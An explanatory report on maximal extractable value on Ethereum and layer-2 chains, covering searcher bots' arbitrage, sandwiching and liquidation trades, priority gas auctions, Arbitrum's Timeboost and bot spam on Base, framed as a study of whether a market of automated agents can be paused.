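# Trading bots on public blockchains as a market of machines that no single operator can pause

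## What is a searcher bot, and what does it do?

A searcher is a person or firm that runs a trading bot on a public blockchain; the word also covers the bot itself. The bot scans the chain's data for a transaction that would earn money if it ran at a particular point in the sequence, builds that transaction, and submits it with a payment for that position. This profit is called maximal extractable value (MEV), which is what someone can earn by choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues introduced the term in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019) after watching bots bid up fees against one another on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. The M originally stood for "miner" but changed to "maximal" after Ethereum gave up mining in 2022.

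Many competing owners run these bots, and no company operates the market they trade in. This makes the market a useful case for studying whether a large economy of automated agents, including AI agents, could have an off switch. Each owner can shut down their own bot, but whether anyone can shut down all of them depends on how the bots make money and whom they rely on to do it.

### Blocks, fees and the mempool

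A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. On Ethereum, an account holder changes the ledger by signing an instruction called a transaction, which might send ETH (the chain's currency) to someone or run a program. Transactions go into blocks. Within a block they run one at a time, so each starts with the balances and prices left by the previous one, and most of what searchers do depends on this.

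Validators add new blocks to the chain. To become one, a participant deposits 32 ETH, which the protocol can destroy if the validator cheats. Time is divided into 12-second slots, according to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a guide on ethereum.org. For each slot, the protocol picks one validator at random to propose the next block. Other validators re-run the block's transactions and vote on whether it is valid.

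The sender of every transaction pays for the computation it uses, which Ethereum measures in units of gas. The payment consists of a base fee, which the network destroys, and a priority fee, which goes to the validator that produces the block. *Transactions*, another ethereum.org guide, gives the example of a plain transfer of 1 ETH, which uses 21,000 gas. At a base fee of 190 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH) and a priority fee of 10 gwei, the sender pays 0.0042 ETH in fees, of which the network destroys 0.00399 and the validator receives 0.00021. An ordinary user adds the priority fee to avoid waiting, but a searcher may pay thousands of times more to beat another searcher to a particular spot in the block.

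A transaction normally waits in the mempool, a pool of pending transactions that anyone can read, before it is included in a block. Grieve and Seira point out in *The Key Neutrality of Baselayer Markets*, a 2025 letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that every computer on the network keeps its own list of these transactions, so two sent a second apart can arrive in different orders in different parts of the world. Nobody can say for certain which came first, and whoever assembles the block decides the order. Most validators now leave this to specialist firms called block builders, and searchers send these firms much of their work privately.

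Layer-2 chains are faster chains that settle on Ethereum. A sequencer, usually a single company, orders their transactions, and the chains described in *There Will Be Spam* (2026) have no public mempool for bots to read. Bots on these chains increasingly send cheap transactions speculatively, and each transaction checks for an opportunity only once it is running.

Programs on Ethereum are called smart contracts, and each consists of code and data stored at an address on the chain. A smart contract runs as its author wrote it whenever someone sends it a transaction, no user controls it, and by default nobody can delete it, according to the ethereum.org page *Introduction to smart contracts*. One contract can call several others within a single transaction. If any step fails and the code does not handle the failure, the chain undoes every change the transaction made, but the sender still owes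 the fee for the computation. A transaction is called atomic because its changes take effect either in full or not at all.

### One arbitrage, step by step

A decentralised exchange is a smart contract for swapping tokens. The commonest kind, an automated market maker, has no list of buyers and sellers. It holds a pool of two tokens, and anyone can trade against the pool. In its documentation Uniswap, the exchange that appears most often in studies of MEV, gives the pricing rule:

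x · y = k

Here x and y are the amounts of the two tokens in the pool, and k is a number that no trade may reduce. A trader who takes out some of one token must put in enough of the other to keep the product of x and y from falling below k. The price of a very small trade is y divided by x, and a large trade moves the price against the trader. Nobody adjusts the pool when the price changes elsewhere, so the prices in two pools for the same pair of tokens drift apart until someone trades between them.

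Suppose pool A holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, a token worth about a dollar, while pool B holds 1,000 ETH and 2,100,000 USDC. ETH costs about $2,000 in A and $2,100 in B. Leaving fees aside, a searcher who buys q ETH from A and sells them to B faces these amounts:

```
cost in A       = 2,000,000 × q / (1,000 − q)
proceeds from B = 2,100,000 × q / (1,000 + q)
```

With q = 1 the searcher pays $2,002, receives about $2,098 and makes $96. A bigger trade earns more in total, but every extra ETH raises the price in A and lowers it in B. The gain peaks at the size that makes the two prices equal:

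```
(1,000 + q) / (1,000 − q) = √(2,100,000 / 2,000,000) ≈ 1.0247
q ≈ 12.2
```

The searcher buys about 12.2 ETH in pool A for about $24,695 and sells it in pool B for about $25,305, making a profit of about $610. Afterwards ETH costs about $2,050 in both pools, so no profit remains. A larger trade would earn less. At 24.4 ETH the profit falls to zero, and beyond that the searcher loses money.

Now suppose a rival's identical trade executes just before the searcher's. The two pools' prices are already in line, so the same two swaps would lose the searcher about $610. If the searcher sent the swaps as separate transactions, it might buy the ETH in A and only then discover that the good price in B was gone. Searchers avoid this by having one contract make both swaps in a single transaction and raise an error if it ends with less USDC than it started with. The chain then undoes both swaps. The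 searcher may owe some gas for the attempt, but is never left holding 12.2 ETH that it can't sell at the expected price.

Daian and colleagues found real trades of this kind in 2018. In one, someone had offered to buy an obscure token, Free Coin, at ten times the market rate, apparently because of a typing error. A bot bought the tokens from another trader and sold them to this buyer in a single transaction. Daian and colleagues note that in conventional arbitrage, one of the two trades is highly likely to succeed while the other fails. That cannot happen here, because trades in a single transaction either both succeed or both fail.

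The searcher does not need to own the $24,695. It can borrow the money through a flash loan, which requires no collateral but must be repaid with a fee before the transaction ends. If the contract does not repay it, the chain reverses the whole transaction, including the loan. Aave, a lending protocol, starts the fee at 0.05%, or about $12 on this trade.

The searcher keeps very little of the $610. If each pool charged 0.3% per swap, swap fees and the loan fee would reduce the profit to roughly $450. Since anyone can see the gap and attempt the same trade, rivals bid for first place through the priority fee. According to ethereum.org's page *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, the winning bid in highly competitive arbitrage is 90% of the revenue or more. At 90%, the searcher in this example would keep about $45.

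### The four main trades

The two-pool trade above is atomic arbitrage, which depends on other people's transactions. Seoev, Kurinova and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of MEV*, examined more than a million blocks on Polygon, an Ethereum-compatible chain, and could trace most such opportunities to one earlier transaction. The sums are usually small, but in the week of March 9, 2026, a user of Aave's website accepted a terrible price and swapped about $50 million for tokens worth about $35,000. A searcher paid a priority fee of $34 million for the place immediately behind that swap, so most of the user's loss went to whoever produced the block. The fee was the highest that Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026), in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I*, observed in several years of data. The arbitrage itself did no further harm and restored the price for the next person to trade.

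Arbitrage against a centralised exchange works on the same principle, but half of the trade happens outside the blockchain. When the price of ETH rises on an exchange such as Binance, Uniswap pools keep the old price until the next block. A searcher buys ETH from the pool and sells it on the exchange. No contract can guarantee that both trades succeed or both fail, because the exchange records the sale on its own books. The searcher therefore holds the tokens for a while and bears the risk that their price moves, which traders call inventory risk.

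The big firms hold their tokens only briefly. Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, could not observe the sales at the exchange, so they looked for when each searcher's typical paper profit peaked. For the trading firm SCP, the peak came half a second after the start of the slot, and for Wintermute, another trading firm, it came a second later. Four smaller searchers showed no peak within ten seconds, and Wu and colleagues infer that they probably held their tokens longer. Capital, fast connections and low trading fees at the exchange give searchers an advantage in this business. Flash loans don't help, because they must be repaid before the second half of the trade.

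This trade helps anyone about to swap, because it keeps on-chain prices in line with prices elsewhere. Liquidity providers, the people who deposited the tokens in the pool, lose money because the searcher always buys from them below the market price or sells to them above it. Ordinary users probably bear some of the cost too. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) treats the priority fees that arbitrageurs pay as a cost that ultimately reaches these users through worse prices.

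Sandwiching is simpler to judge, because only the searcher and the block's producer gain from it. Suppose a user sends 100,000 USDC to pool A to buy ETH. Without interference, the user would get 47.6 ETH. A searcher who sees the order coming spends 50,000 USDC just before it and receives 24.4 ETH, which pushes the price up. The user's order then goes through at the worse price and brings in only 45.4 ETH, 2.2 ETH less. The searcher immediately sells the 24.4 ETH back for about $54,930, making about $4,930. Users can limit the damage by setting a minimum amount they will accept, but a searcher will generally push the price about as far as that limit allows. Even the ethereum.org page, which makes a substantial case for MEV, calls the result unequivocally worse for users.

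A sandwich takes at least three transactions, with the victim's in the middle, so atomicity doesn't protect the bot. The bot also has to see the victim's order in advance, so users can defend themselves by keeping their trades out of the mempool. Rosenmayr and Samadi find that 92% of volume on decentralised exchanges now takes private routes. Even so, *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) confirmed 2,932 sandwich attacks on trades sent privately in November and December 2024, which cost the victims about $409,000. Half of the attacks earned $16.35 or less, and one address was attacked 28 times.

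The last of the main trades is liquidation. Someone who borrows from a lending protocol such as Aave must first deposit collateral worth more than the loan. If prices move so that the collateral no longer covers the debt by the required margin, the protocol lets anyone repay some of the debt and take collateral at a discount. Searchers race to make these repayments, which help lenders get their money back, and the borrower pays for this through the discount.

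Grieve and Seira argue that most of these activities make the system sturdier and its prices more accurate. They work for Paradigm, an investor in Flashbots, which builds software for this market, and they were writing to persuade a regulator not to intervene. Still, their claim seems right for atomic arbitrage and for liquidation in ordinary conditions. It is only half right for arbitrage against centralised exchanges, where liquidity providers pay for the gains, and it is wrong for sandwiching. Stopping "MEV bots" as a class would stop the useful trades along with the predatory ones, and lending protocols would have to find another way to collect bad debts.

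### How large the market is, and who dominates it

The best current figures come from Rosenmayr and Samadi, who published them in August 2026 for the investment firm Greenfield. Greenfield has a commercial interest in the subject because it owns part of the parent company of Titan, a leading block builder, and has invested in CoW Protocol and NuConstruct, two other businesses connected with how transactions reach the chain. The figures use public blockchain data, and anyone can re-run the queries behind them, though the choice of labels is harder to check.

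By this count, MEV accounts for 66–80% of all priority fees on Ethereum in a typical week, and for 69% over a 45-day window around May 2026. About 49% of the volume on Uniswap, the chain's best-known exchange, comes from bots making the three trades that Rosenmayr and Samadi track: both kinds of arbitrage, which correct prices, and sandwiching, which exploits other people's orders. Arbitrage against centralised exchanges accounts for 38 of those 49 percentage points. Liquidations are not a separate category, and the true MEV share is probably a little higher because searchers often change their contract addresses.

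A large share of fees doesn't necessarily mean a growing business, because total spending on priority fees has fallen considerably since early 2024, when retail traders chasing new tokens through bots on the messaging app Telegram paid much of it. The share also reflects how hard searchers are competing. Sandwiching's share of MEV fees had been shrinking for two years before it jumped back to between 35% and 51%. Rosenmayr and Samadi suspect a price war, because the leading sandwich bot was spending about three times as much on fees per dollar traded as it had four weeks earlier.

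The pattern is similar on Base, a layer-2 chain, where transactions on decentralised exchanges made up a fifth of all transactions but accounted for 70% of priority fees in June 2025 and 58% in August. Anchuri and colleagues assembled a panel of 3,032 searchers there.

Despite such numbers, a handful of searchers take most of the business in two of the trades:

- In arbitrage against centralised exchanges, two searchers pay 83% of the priority fees. One is Wintermute. The other is an address beginning 0xbdb3ba, whose owner Rosenmayr and Samadi could not identify.
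- In sandwiching, a single searcher with the pseudonym jaredfromsubway has paid 70–85% of the fees for years. A newcomer has lately reached about 20%. These figures predate an incident in which someone drained more than $15 million from jaredfromsubway's main contract.
- In atomic arbitrage no searcher regularly dominates. Flash loans let a newcomer trade without capital, and the biggest openings come from other people's accidents, which nobody can schedule.

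Fees show which searchers are active but not how much they earn. The fullest evidence on earnings is the study by Wu and colleagues, which estimated the revenue of 19 searchers from about 7.2 million arbitrages against centralised exchanges between August 2023 and March 2025. Some of the researchers work at Flashbots, the Ethereum Foundation, Consensys and Paradigm, so this study also comes partly from inside the industry. "Kayle" and "Shen" in the table are names the researchers invented for anonymous addresses.

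| Searcher | Estimated revenue | Paid to block builders | Estimated profit | Median profit per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $71.4m | $47.1m | $24.3m | $1.65 |
| SCP | $71.1m | $57.4m | $13.7m | $0.86 |
| Kayle | $28.3m | $16.0m | $12.3m | $1.15 |
| Shen | $18.1m | $6.3m | $11.8m | $3.77 |
| All 19 searchers | $233.8m | about $144m | about $90m | – |

Wintermute, SCP and Kayle took about 73% of the revenue over the whole period and about 90% by early 2025, which fits the 2026 picture of a trade with room for two or three firms. The sources differ more on profit. The 19 searchers in the table kept about 39% of their revenue, whereas Rosenmayr and Samadi assume an average margin of about 10%, rising to 30% on the largest opportunities. Wu and colleagues describe their own estimate as an upper bound, since they could not see how far a searcher's sale at the exchange moved the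 price. But the estimate could also understate what SCP and Wintermute kept, because each belonged to the same group as a block builder and part of what they paid stayed in that group. An independent searcher's margin may lie between the two figures, but neither source establishes this.

Totals for MEV as a whole are even less certain. The survey *SoK* (2026) cites Chi and colleagues, who remeasured arbitrage and sandwiching and put the total at about $675 million for the years before September 2022. They concluded that earlier methods had missed some cases and counted others wrongly.

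The largest searchers change over time. SCP and Wintermute together accounted for roughly half of the fees in arbitrage against centralised exchanges in the first half of 2024, and more than 75% by April 2025. SCP's share began to fall in December 2025 and dropped to about 5% as others took over its trades. Wintermute's share rose to 70%, and within months the unidentified 0xbdb3ba had caught up with it. This kind of arbitrage fell to 5% of Uniswap volume around the start of 2026 and has since recovered to 38%. A calm market is a likelier explanation for the drop than SCP's retreat, because Rosenmayr and Samadi find that arbitrage's share of volume closely follows price volatility.

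### What "no operator can pause it" would mean

A single bot can be paused. It is a program on somebody's server, usually paired with a contract on the chain, and the contract cannot start a transaction by itself. If the owner shuts down the server or stops signing transactions, the bot stops. A court or a thief who gets the owner's keys can also stop it. This has little effect on everyone else, because the price gap that the bot would have closed is still there for the next bidder, as SCP's competitors found.

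Whether anyone can pause a single application depends on what its developers wrote. Uniswap states that once its core contracts are on the chain, no one can pause them or reverse a trade. But developers can also write a pause function into a contract and keep the key to it. Pausing a lending protocol this way would temporarily stop liquidations there, while arbitrage between exchanges would continue.

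Whether anyone can pause the bots on a single chain depends on who orders its transactions. A layer-2 chain with one sequencer has an operator, and if that company stops ordering transactions, the bots on that chain have nothing to win. Ethereum has no such operator. A different validator proposes each block, so if one refuses to include a transaction, the next can include it 12 seconds later. Validators with a third of all staked ETH could prevent blocks from becoming final by withholding their votes, but new blocks would still appear. After four epochs without finality, about 26 minutes, the protocol would start reducing those validators' deposits.

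To pause the whole market, a single party would have to be able to stop every bot on every chain where searchers operate. This is the meaning of "halt" worth arguing about, and it requires much more than stopping one bot, one application or one kind of transaction. Searchers can also move between chains, and *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* describes them leaving Ethereum for other chains as competition there grew.

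A market without an operator can still have chokepoints, which are parties or interfaces that handle so much activity that closing one would stop or delay it. High market share alone does not create one. If Jaredfromsubway disappeared, with its 70–85% of the sandwich trade, the newcomer with 20% could take over its business. Binance is closer to being a chokepoint, because a searcher who loses access there loses a main venue for half of the trade. Any block builder that searchers cannot do without is also closer to being one.

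## How do the bots bid against one another?

On a chain that sorts transactions by fee, bots that find the same price gap bid up their fees to go first. Daian and colleagues named this contest a priority gas auction (PGA). It has no auctioneer and no announced closing time.

### Bidding by replacement

In 2018 Ethereum still relied on miners, who competed to find the next block. Whoever found it chose its transactions and kept their fees. An auction between two bots went like this:

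1. A bot found an opportunity and broadcast a transaction to take it. The fee it offered per unit of gas was its opening bid.
2. A rival bot read this transaction in the mempool and broadcast its own at a higher fee.
3. The first bot replaced its transaction with a new version at a still higher fee.
4. Both bots kept replacing their transactions until a miner found a block.

A bot can replace its bid because every account numbers its transactions and the chain accepts only one transaction per number. If a bot sends two versions with the same number, miners take the one that pays more. Parity, the most common Ethereum software at the time, passed on a replacement only if it raised the bot's own previous fee by at least 12.5%, but a bot could beat a rival's fee by any amount.

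The losing bot usually pays something too, because its last bid is still a valid transaction and the miner earns a fee by including it even though the trade fails.

### One auction, bid by bid

A finished block shows only the last bid from each bot. To see the rest, Daian and colleagues ran six computers in different parts of the world over nine months and recorded bids as they passed through the network. One of the auctions they caught was for the mispriced Free Coin order, on November 15, 2018. These are some of the bids, in gwei per unit of gas:

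| Seconds elapsed | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 25.10 | |
| 1.593 | | 25.00 |
| 1.624 | | 28.75 |
| 1.679 | 28.81 | |
| 4.949 | 134.02 (won) | |
| 5.599 | | 133.76 (failed) |
| 13.416 | 7,716.48 | |
| 13.759 | | 8,856.24 |

Bot B first bid slightly less than A's opening bid, then 31 milliseconds later raised its bid by 15%. After another 55 milliseconds, A bid 28.81 gwei, 0.06 gwei more than B. In all, A sent 42 bids and B sent 43.

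The block contained A's bid of 134.02 gwei per unit of gas and B's bid of 133.76. A used 113,265 gas, so it paid 0.0152 ETH (about $5) for a trade that brought in 0.79 ETH (about $267). B's transaction failed after using 33,547 gas, which cost B about $1.50.

Both bots kept bidding for another eight seconds, presumably because they had not yet learned of the block. At the amount of gas A used, B's final bid of 8,856 gwei would have cost 1.00 ETH, more than the trade was worth. Raising its bid could still make sense, because B would have lost about 0.21 ETH by winning at that price, compared with about 0.26 ETH for a failed transaction if it had stopped at its previous bid of 7,701 gwei and lost. A owed its 98% share of the revenue largely to luck, since both bots would have lost money if the block had closed the auction eight seconds later.

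### Why not bid the whole prize at once?

Daian and colleagues built a model of this contest with two players and a prize of $1. Each player sees the other's bids after a short delay, must wait briefly between its own raises, and must raise by at least a minimum amount. The winner pays its full bid and the loser pays part of its last one. The block arrives at random, after 15 seconds on average, and the players can't use the time already elapsed to predict how long is left.

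Repeated bidding is worthwhile because the auction ends at a random time, so a player who holds back may miss the block. In a sealed-bid auction, where each player bids once without seeing the other's offer, both would bid almost the full dollar. If the smallest possible step is ε, each would bid 1 − ε, win half the time and expect to earn ε/2, which is almost nothing. The same would happen with a known closing time, since both players could wait until the last instant to bid.

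The researchers saw bots use two simple strategies. A blind raiser starts with a bid and multiplies it by a fixed factor at regular intervals, whatever its rival does. A counterbidder waits for its rival's bid and tops it by as little as the rules allow. Counterbidding depends on speed. Blind raising can win if a rival's bid takes longer to arrive than the rival needs to raise again, because the counterbidder is then always answering an old bid. The bots' response times fell steadily over the months of recording.

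Both players would do better if they raised their bids slowly, because higher bids give more of the profit to the miner. In the model, they can do this without any agreement or contact by taking turns at regular times and each raising by the minimum. If one bids early or too high, the other immediately bids so much that neither can profit, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger.

Whether cheating is profitable depends on how quickly the other player notices. Daian and colleagues estimated a delay of 0.1 seconds, and the chance of a block arriving in that time is only about 0.7%. A player that cheats gains that small chance of winning unopposed but gives up its share of all the later turns. They calculated that with turns 0.4 seconds apart, cooperation remains the better choice throughout the 17 rounds it takes for minimum raises to use up the prize. Cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium,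 meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. If the delay is long enough, cheating becomes profitable at some turn. Both players can foresee this, so cooperation fails at that turn and at every earlier one.

The data fit the model in one respect, because the bots' typical raises settled over time at either the 12.5% minimum or 15%. Winners kept a median of 65% of the money across 138,948 arbitrages, although most of those had no rival bidder. Even in contested auctions, the average winner kept more than half.

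This is better evidence of restraint than of cooperation. A bot that was not cooperating would also counterbid with the smallest raise that put it ahead, as bot A did with 28.81. Daian and colleagues claim only that the bots were moving towards cooperation. They put total arbitrage revenue at more than $6 million by early 2019. This is a lower bound because they counted only trades on a handful of exchanges that gained in every token involved.

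They also expected sealed bids to replace open bidding once Ethereum moved from mining to proof of stake, because bidders would know in advance who would produce the next block and when. Sealed bids did take over, through private bundle auctions, but *MEV Ecosystem Evolution From Ethereum 1.0* (Rasheed, Desai and colleagues, 2024) dates the start of those auctions to before the switch. The winning bots' share has since shrunk much as the model of sealed bids predicts, to 10% or less in highly competitive arbitrage.

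### When a block is worth rewriting

Large profits from ordering transactions also affect miners. An Ethereum block in early 2019 contained an arbitrage with revenue of 101.6 ETH. The standard reward for mining it was 3 ETH, and ordinary fees came to 0.022 ETH. A rival miner could earn far more by replacing that block with its own version and taking the arbitrage than by honestly adding the next block.

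In what Daian and colleagues called a time-bandit attack, the attacker goes back to an earlier point in the chain and builds a new history from there, inserting its own trades where it now knows they would make a profit. Under proof of work, the network would adopt the new history if the attacker had more computing power than everyone else combined, and the attacker could rent that power.

Suppose a token rises from $1 to $3 after a day in which people traded $1 million of it with an automated market maker. An attacker who rewrites that day's blockchain history can take the buyer's side of every trade at the old price and make $2 million. In March 2019, renting a majority of Ethereum's computing power for 24 hours cost an estimated $1.78 million, which would leave a profit of about $220,000. The example favors the attacker by assuming that enough equipment could be rented and that the market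 would still pay $3 for the tokens. The researchers were warning about incentives and did not report an actual attack.

Renting computers no longer helps an attacker under proof of stake. Rasheed and colleagues explain that a validator that proposes two competing blocks, or votes for both, can lose part of its deposit. This makes an attack more expensive but does not remove the reward. In March 2026, one searcher paid a $34 million fee to the producer of a single block.

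### Ten short auctions instead of one long one

Priority gas auctions continue on layer-2 chains such as Base, where the sequencer sorts transactions by priority fee. With no public mempool, each bot has to guess what its rivals will offer. *Priority Is All You Need* (Robinson and White, 2024) says that for such an auction to be fair, the sequencer must sort by fee and must not leave out eligible bids, use or share what it sees in them, or accept late bids from anyone, including itself. Users have to trust the operator to follow most of these rules.

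In July 2025 Base divided each 2-second auction into ten auctions of 200 milliseconds. The fee system stayed the same, so Anchuri and colleagues could try to isolate the effect of auction length. Because the market also changed between June and August, they used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest.

The searchers were 3,032 busy addresses that bid high and whose transactions often failed. The controls were 8,053 addresses that were also busy but did not compete in this way. The raw calculation is short:

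```
searchers' change in priority fee:  −0.1680 gwei
controls' change in priority fee:   +0.0001 gwei
difference:                         −0.168 gwei
```

After adjusting for fixed differences between addresses and for events on particular days, Anchuri and colleagues estimate a fall of 0.187 gwei, or 59% of what the searchers had been paying. This counts as the effect of the shorter auctions only if the two groups' fees would otherwise have moved in parallel. They did so throughout June, but some of the other outcomes failed that test:

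| Outcome | Searchers' change relative to controls | Can the study attribute it to the shorter auctions? |
|---|---|---|
| Priority fee paid | −0.187 gwei | Yes |
| Maximum priority fee offered | −0.228 gwei | Yes |
| Share of fees paid in the first tenth of the block | −72 percentage points | Probably, but the test was weak |
| Share of transactions that failed | +2 percentage points | No, described only |
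| Transactions per address per day | +55 | No, described only |

The failure rate has a further problem, because Anchuri and colleagues had used it to decide which addresses counted as searchers. Their selection also relied partly on behaviour after the change. When they selected searchers using only June data, the fall in fees shrank to 0.120 gwei. Even that may be too large, since addresses picked for unusually high bids in one month will tend to bid less in the next. The change does seem to have lowered fees, but the size of the effect is less certain.

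The likely reason is that prices have less time to move. Anchuri and colleagues write the value of an arbitrage opportunity as

V(B) = κσ²B + J

where B is the length of the auction, σ is the volatility of the price and κ is a constant for each pool. J is the value created by sudden price jumps, which remains however short the auction gets. The bids follow a similar pattern. A searcher with no rival paid about the same under both systems, 0.177 gwei before and 0.164 after, while the extra amount that competition added fell sharply. Shorter auctions also give speed a little more weight, because a high bid can miss its round. At most 1.9–2.7% of contested opportunities, measured by value, went to a lower bidder for this reason.

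The researchers work at Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, another layer-2 chain. Their results had an immediate use there.

### Arbitrum sells a fast lane, then changes its mind

Arbitrum used to process transactions in order of arrival, which rewarded whoever had the fastest connection. In April 2025 it introduced Timeboost, which auctioned priority one minute at a time. Bidders submitted sealed bids before each minute began, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. During that minute, everyone else's transactions waited an extra 200 milliseconds. Timeboost was meant to end the speed race, reduce failed transactions and raise money for the Arbitrum DAO, the body of token holders that governs the chain.

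The fast-lane auctions had raised about $7.1 million by April 2026, but the other results were poor. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025), whose data run to that month, found that three firms, Selini Capital, Wintermute and Kairos, had won 99.74% of the auctions. About 30% of the transactions sent through the fast lane still failed. On average, the winner used the lane in only 11% of the blocks it had paid for.

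The auction needed at least two serious bidders, because the runner-up's bid set the price. Kairos undermined this by buying whole minutes and reselling access one transaction at a time. According to *When Ahead-of-Time Allocation Fails*, a post on Flashbots' forum, the turning point came on February 12, 2026, when Wintermute and Selini began bidding less in the main auction and using Kairos. Once the two strongest rivals were using the same reseller, the average price of a minute fell from roughly $10–30 to $5.65. Arbitrum raised the minimum bid from 0.001 to 0.0075 ETH on February 18 and reversed the increase a week later.

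Reselling also caused some transactions to fail. Messias and Torres re-ran six transactions that Kairos had sent in one block, four of which had failed. Each succeeded when it ran alone at the top of the block. Kairos had apparently approved each one without checking whether they could all succeed together.

Offchain Labs proposed a replacement in *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026). In the discussion that followed, the advisory firm Entropy estimated that 87% of atomic arbitrage and about 98% of liquidations bypassed the fast lane. One trader wrote that bidding against Wintermute was pointless, because a firm with more capital could make more trades in the same minute and so always afford a higher bid.

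The DAO approved the change in September 2026, and priority fees and the new auction took effect on September 23, according to Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61*. Searchers now bid for each transaction in rounds of 125 milliseconds, and pending transactions stay private. Transactions left over from one round move up the queue in the next, so users who pay no priority fee still get their transactions included. The DAO receives 97% of the proceeds. For two years the sequencer's operator may set the round length anywhere from 25 to 250 milliseconds, and Offchain Labs can switch fee collection on or off without another vote.

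It is too early to say how the bots will respond. Anchuri and colleagues offer only rough projections for rounds shorter than Base's 200 milliseconds. As rounds shorten from 200 to 50 milliseconds, winning fees fall by less than 10% in one of their models and by 33–68% in another.

### What failed attempts cost everyone else

On Ethereum, most losing bids now drop out before they reach a block. On layer-2 chains, losing bids take up block space, as do bots' speculative transactions, each of which may check prices in dozens of pools.

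Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* analyzes one such bot on Base. Its successful arbitrage earned $0.12 and paid $0.02 in fees, but the bot made about 350 failed attempts for every success. Together, these attempts used about 132 million gas, about 650 times what a simple two-swap arbitrage needs. In February 2025, bots like this used 56% of Base's gas and paid 14% of its fees. They had taken up almost all of the considerable capacity Base had added over the previous months. Two searchers accounted for more than 80% of this activity. Flashbots was promoting its own auction system as the solution, but academic studies have found waste on a similar scale.

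Studies of these bots count different things. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* measures the gas used by arbitrage bots, whether or not they succeed. *There Will Be Spam* counts transactions whose only effect on the chain is paying a fee. Speculative bots sent only 68% of these on Base and 57% on Optimism, both layer-2 chains. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) separates bots that search for a trade on the chain from bots that choose one beforehand. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) has the newest figures and includes bots that look for liquidations.

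| Source | Period | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashbots | February 2025 | Repeated price checks with no trade | Base: 56% of gas |
| *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* | January–March 2025 | Arbitrage bots, successful or not | Optimism: 55% of gas; Base: 51%; Arbitrum: 7% |
| *There Will Be Spam* | September 2023–July 2025 | Transactions that change nothing | Base: 37% of transactions; Optimism: 24%; Ethereum: 2.6% |
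| Wu and Öz | June 2025–February 2026 | Arbitrage bots that search on the chain | Base: 20% of gas |
| Wang and colleagues | March–June 2026 | Contracts that mostly check prices without trading | Base: mostly below 10% of gas |

On Base, two-thirds of the transactions that changed nothing were technically successful, because the bot checked for an opportunity, found none and stopped. A count of failed transactions would leave these out, but every computer that keeps a full copy of the chain still has to process and store them. A full archive of Base takes up 9.0 terabytes, against 3.5 for Ethereum, which is eight years older. Wang and colleagues report that Etherscan and other data services ended free access to their Base data because of the cost.

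The bots can afford so many failures only because each one costs almost nothing. If the trade Flashbots examined was typical, the bot's owner broke even only when a failed attempt cost less than about three hundredths of a cent. Whoever sets a chain's fees can therefore influence bots they don't control. Base introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and had raised it in steps to 0.005 gwei by late February. At that price, with ETH at $2,000, one of those failed attempts would cost about 2.6 cents.

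Speculative bots' share of Base's gas fell from 27% just before the change to mostly below 10% from March 2026. Over the first two steps, their gas use fell by 40% and 55%, while everyone else's grew. Arbitrum doubled its own minimum in January 2026 with a much weaker effect, as the bots' share fell only from 21.5% to 20.0% over 90 days. These before-and-after comparisons have no control group, so they are less reliable than the estimate of Base's bidding fees. They are consistent with what happened when Base cut its target for gas per block in June 2025, when speculative bots' use fell by 34% in a month and other use fell by 24%.

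Wu and Öz find that the rules also changed which bots survived. Bots that searched on the chain made 23% of the arbitrages in their sample but produced 95% of the wasted attempts. The switch to 200-millisecond auctions disadvantaged those that checked the most pools, because a transaction that needs a lot of gas may not fit into the earliest slice of a block. Higher minimum fees then drove out bots that found too few opportunities to pay for their failed attempts.

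Fees and auction rules influence bots only by changing how much they can expect to earn, so a more profitable market can undo their effect. A burst of token launches in September 2025 temporarily brought many searching bots back to Base. Two later increases in Base's minimum gas price, in January and February 2026, coincided with rises of 104% and 48% in the gas that speculative bots used. Wang and colleagues suggest that these rises occurred because volatile prices had created more opportunities for arbitrage.

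## Do liquidation bots steady a falling market or make it fall faster?

Liquidation bots are most active when prices collapse. They protect lenders by closing risky loans, but they usually sell the collateral into a falling market, which can lower the price further and put other loans at risk. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how easily the market can absorb the collateral and how much debt would become open to liquidation if the price fell slightly more.

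### How a liquidation works

A lending protocol doesn't know who its borrowers are and can't sue them, so it needs a rule for when a loan has become too risky. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations*, set out the terms that most protocols use:

- The liquidation threshold is the share of the collateral's value that counts towards backing the debt.
- The health factor compares that share with the debt. Once it falls below 1, anyone may liquidate the loan.
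- The close factor is the largest part of the debt that a liquidator may repay at one time.
- The liquidation bonus is the extra collateral that the liquidator receives on top of the value of the debt repaid.

```
health factor    = collateral value × liquidation threshold / debt
collateral taken = debt repaid × (1 + liquidation bonus)
```

Suppose someone deposits 10 ETH and borrows $15,000 in a dollar token. The threshold is 0.8, the close factor is 50% and the bonus is 5%.

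```
at $2,000 per ETH:   20,000 × 0.8 / 15,000 = 1.07
at $1,850 per ETH:   18,500 × 0.8 / 15,000 = 0.99
```

The loan can be liquidated once ETH falls below $1,875. At $1,850, a bot repays half of the debt, $7,500, and takes $7,875 of ETH (about 4.26 ETH), earning $375 before costs. The borrower still has 5.74 ETH, worth $10,625, against a remaining debt of $7,500, and the health factor rises to about 1.13.

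This is a poor deal for the borrower, because repaying $1,250 would have brought the health factor back to 1 and cost only $62.50 in bonus. Qin and colleagues found that protocols with a fixed bonus generally let bots sell more collateral than the loan requires. Protocols allow this because a loan at exactly 1 would drop below it again at the next small dip in price, and many tiny liquidations would take up scarce block space. Some protocols let a bot repay the whole debt once the health factor falls below a second, lower limit.

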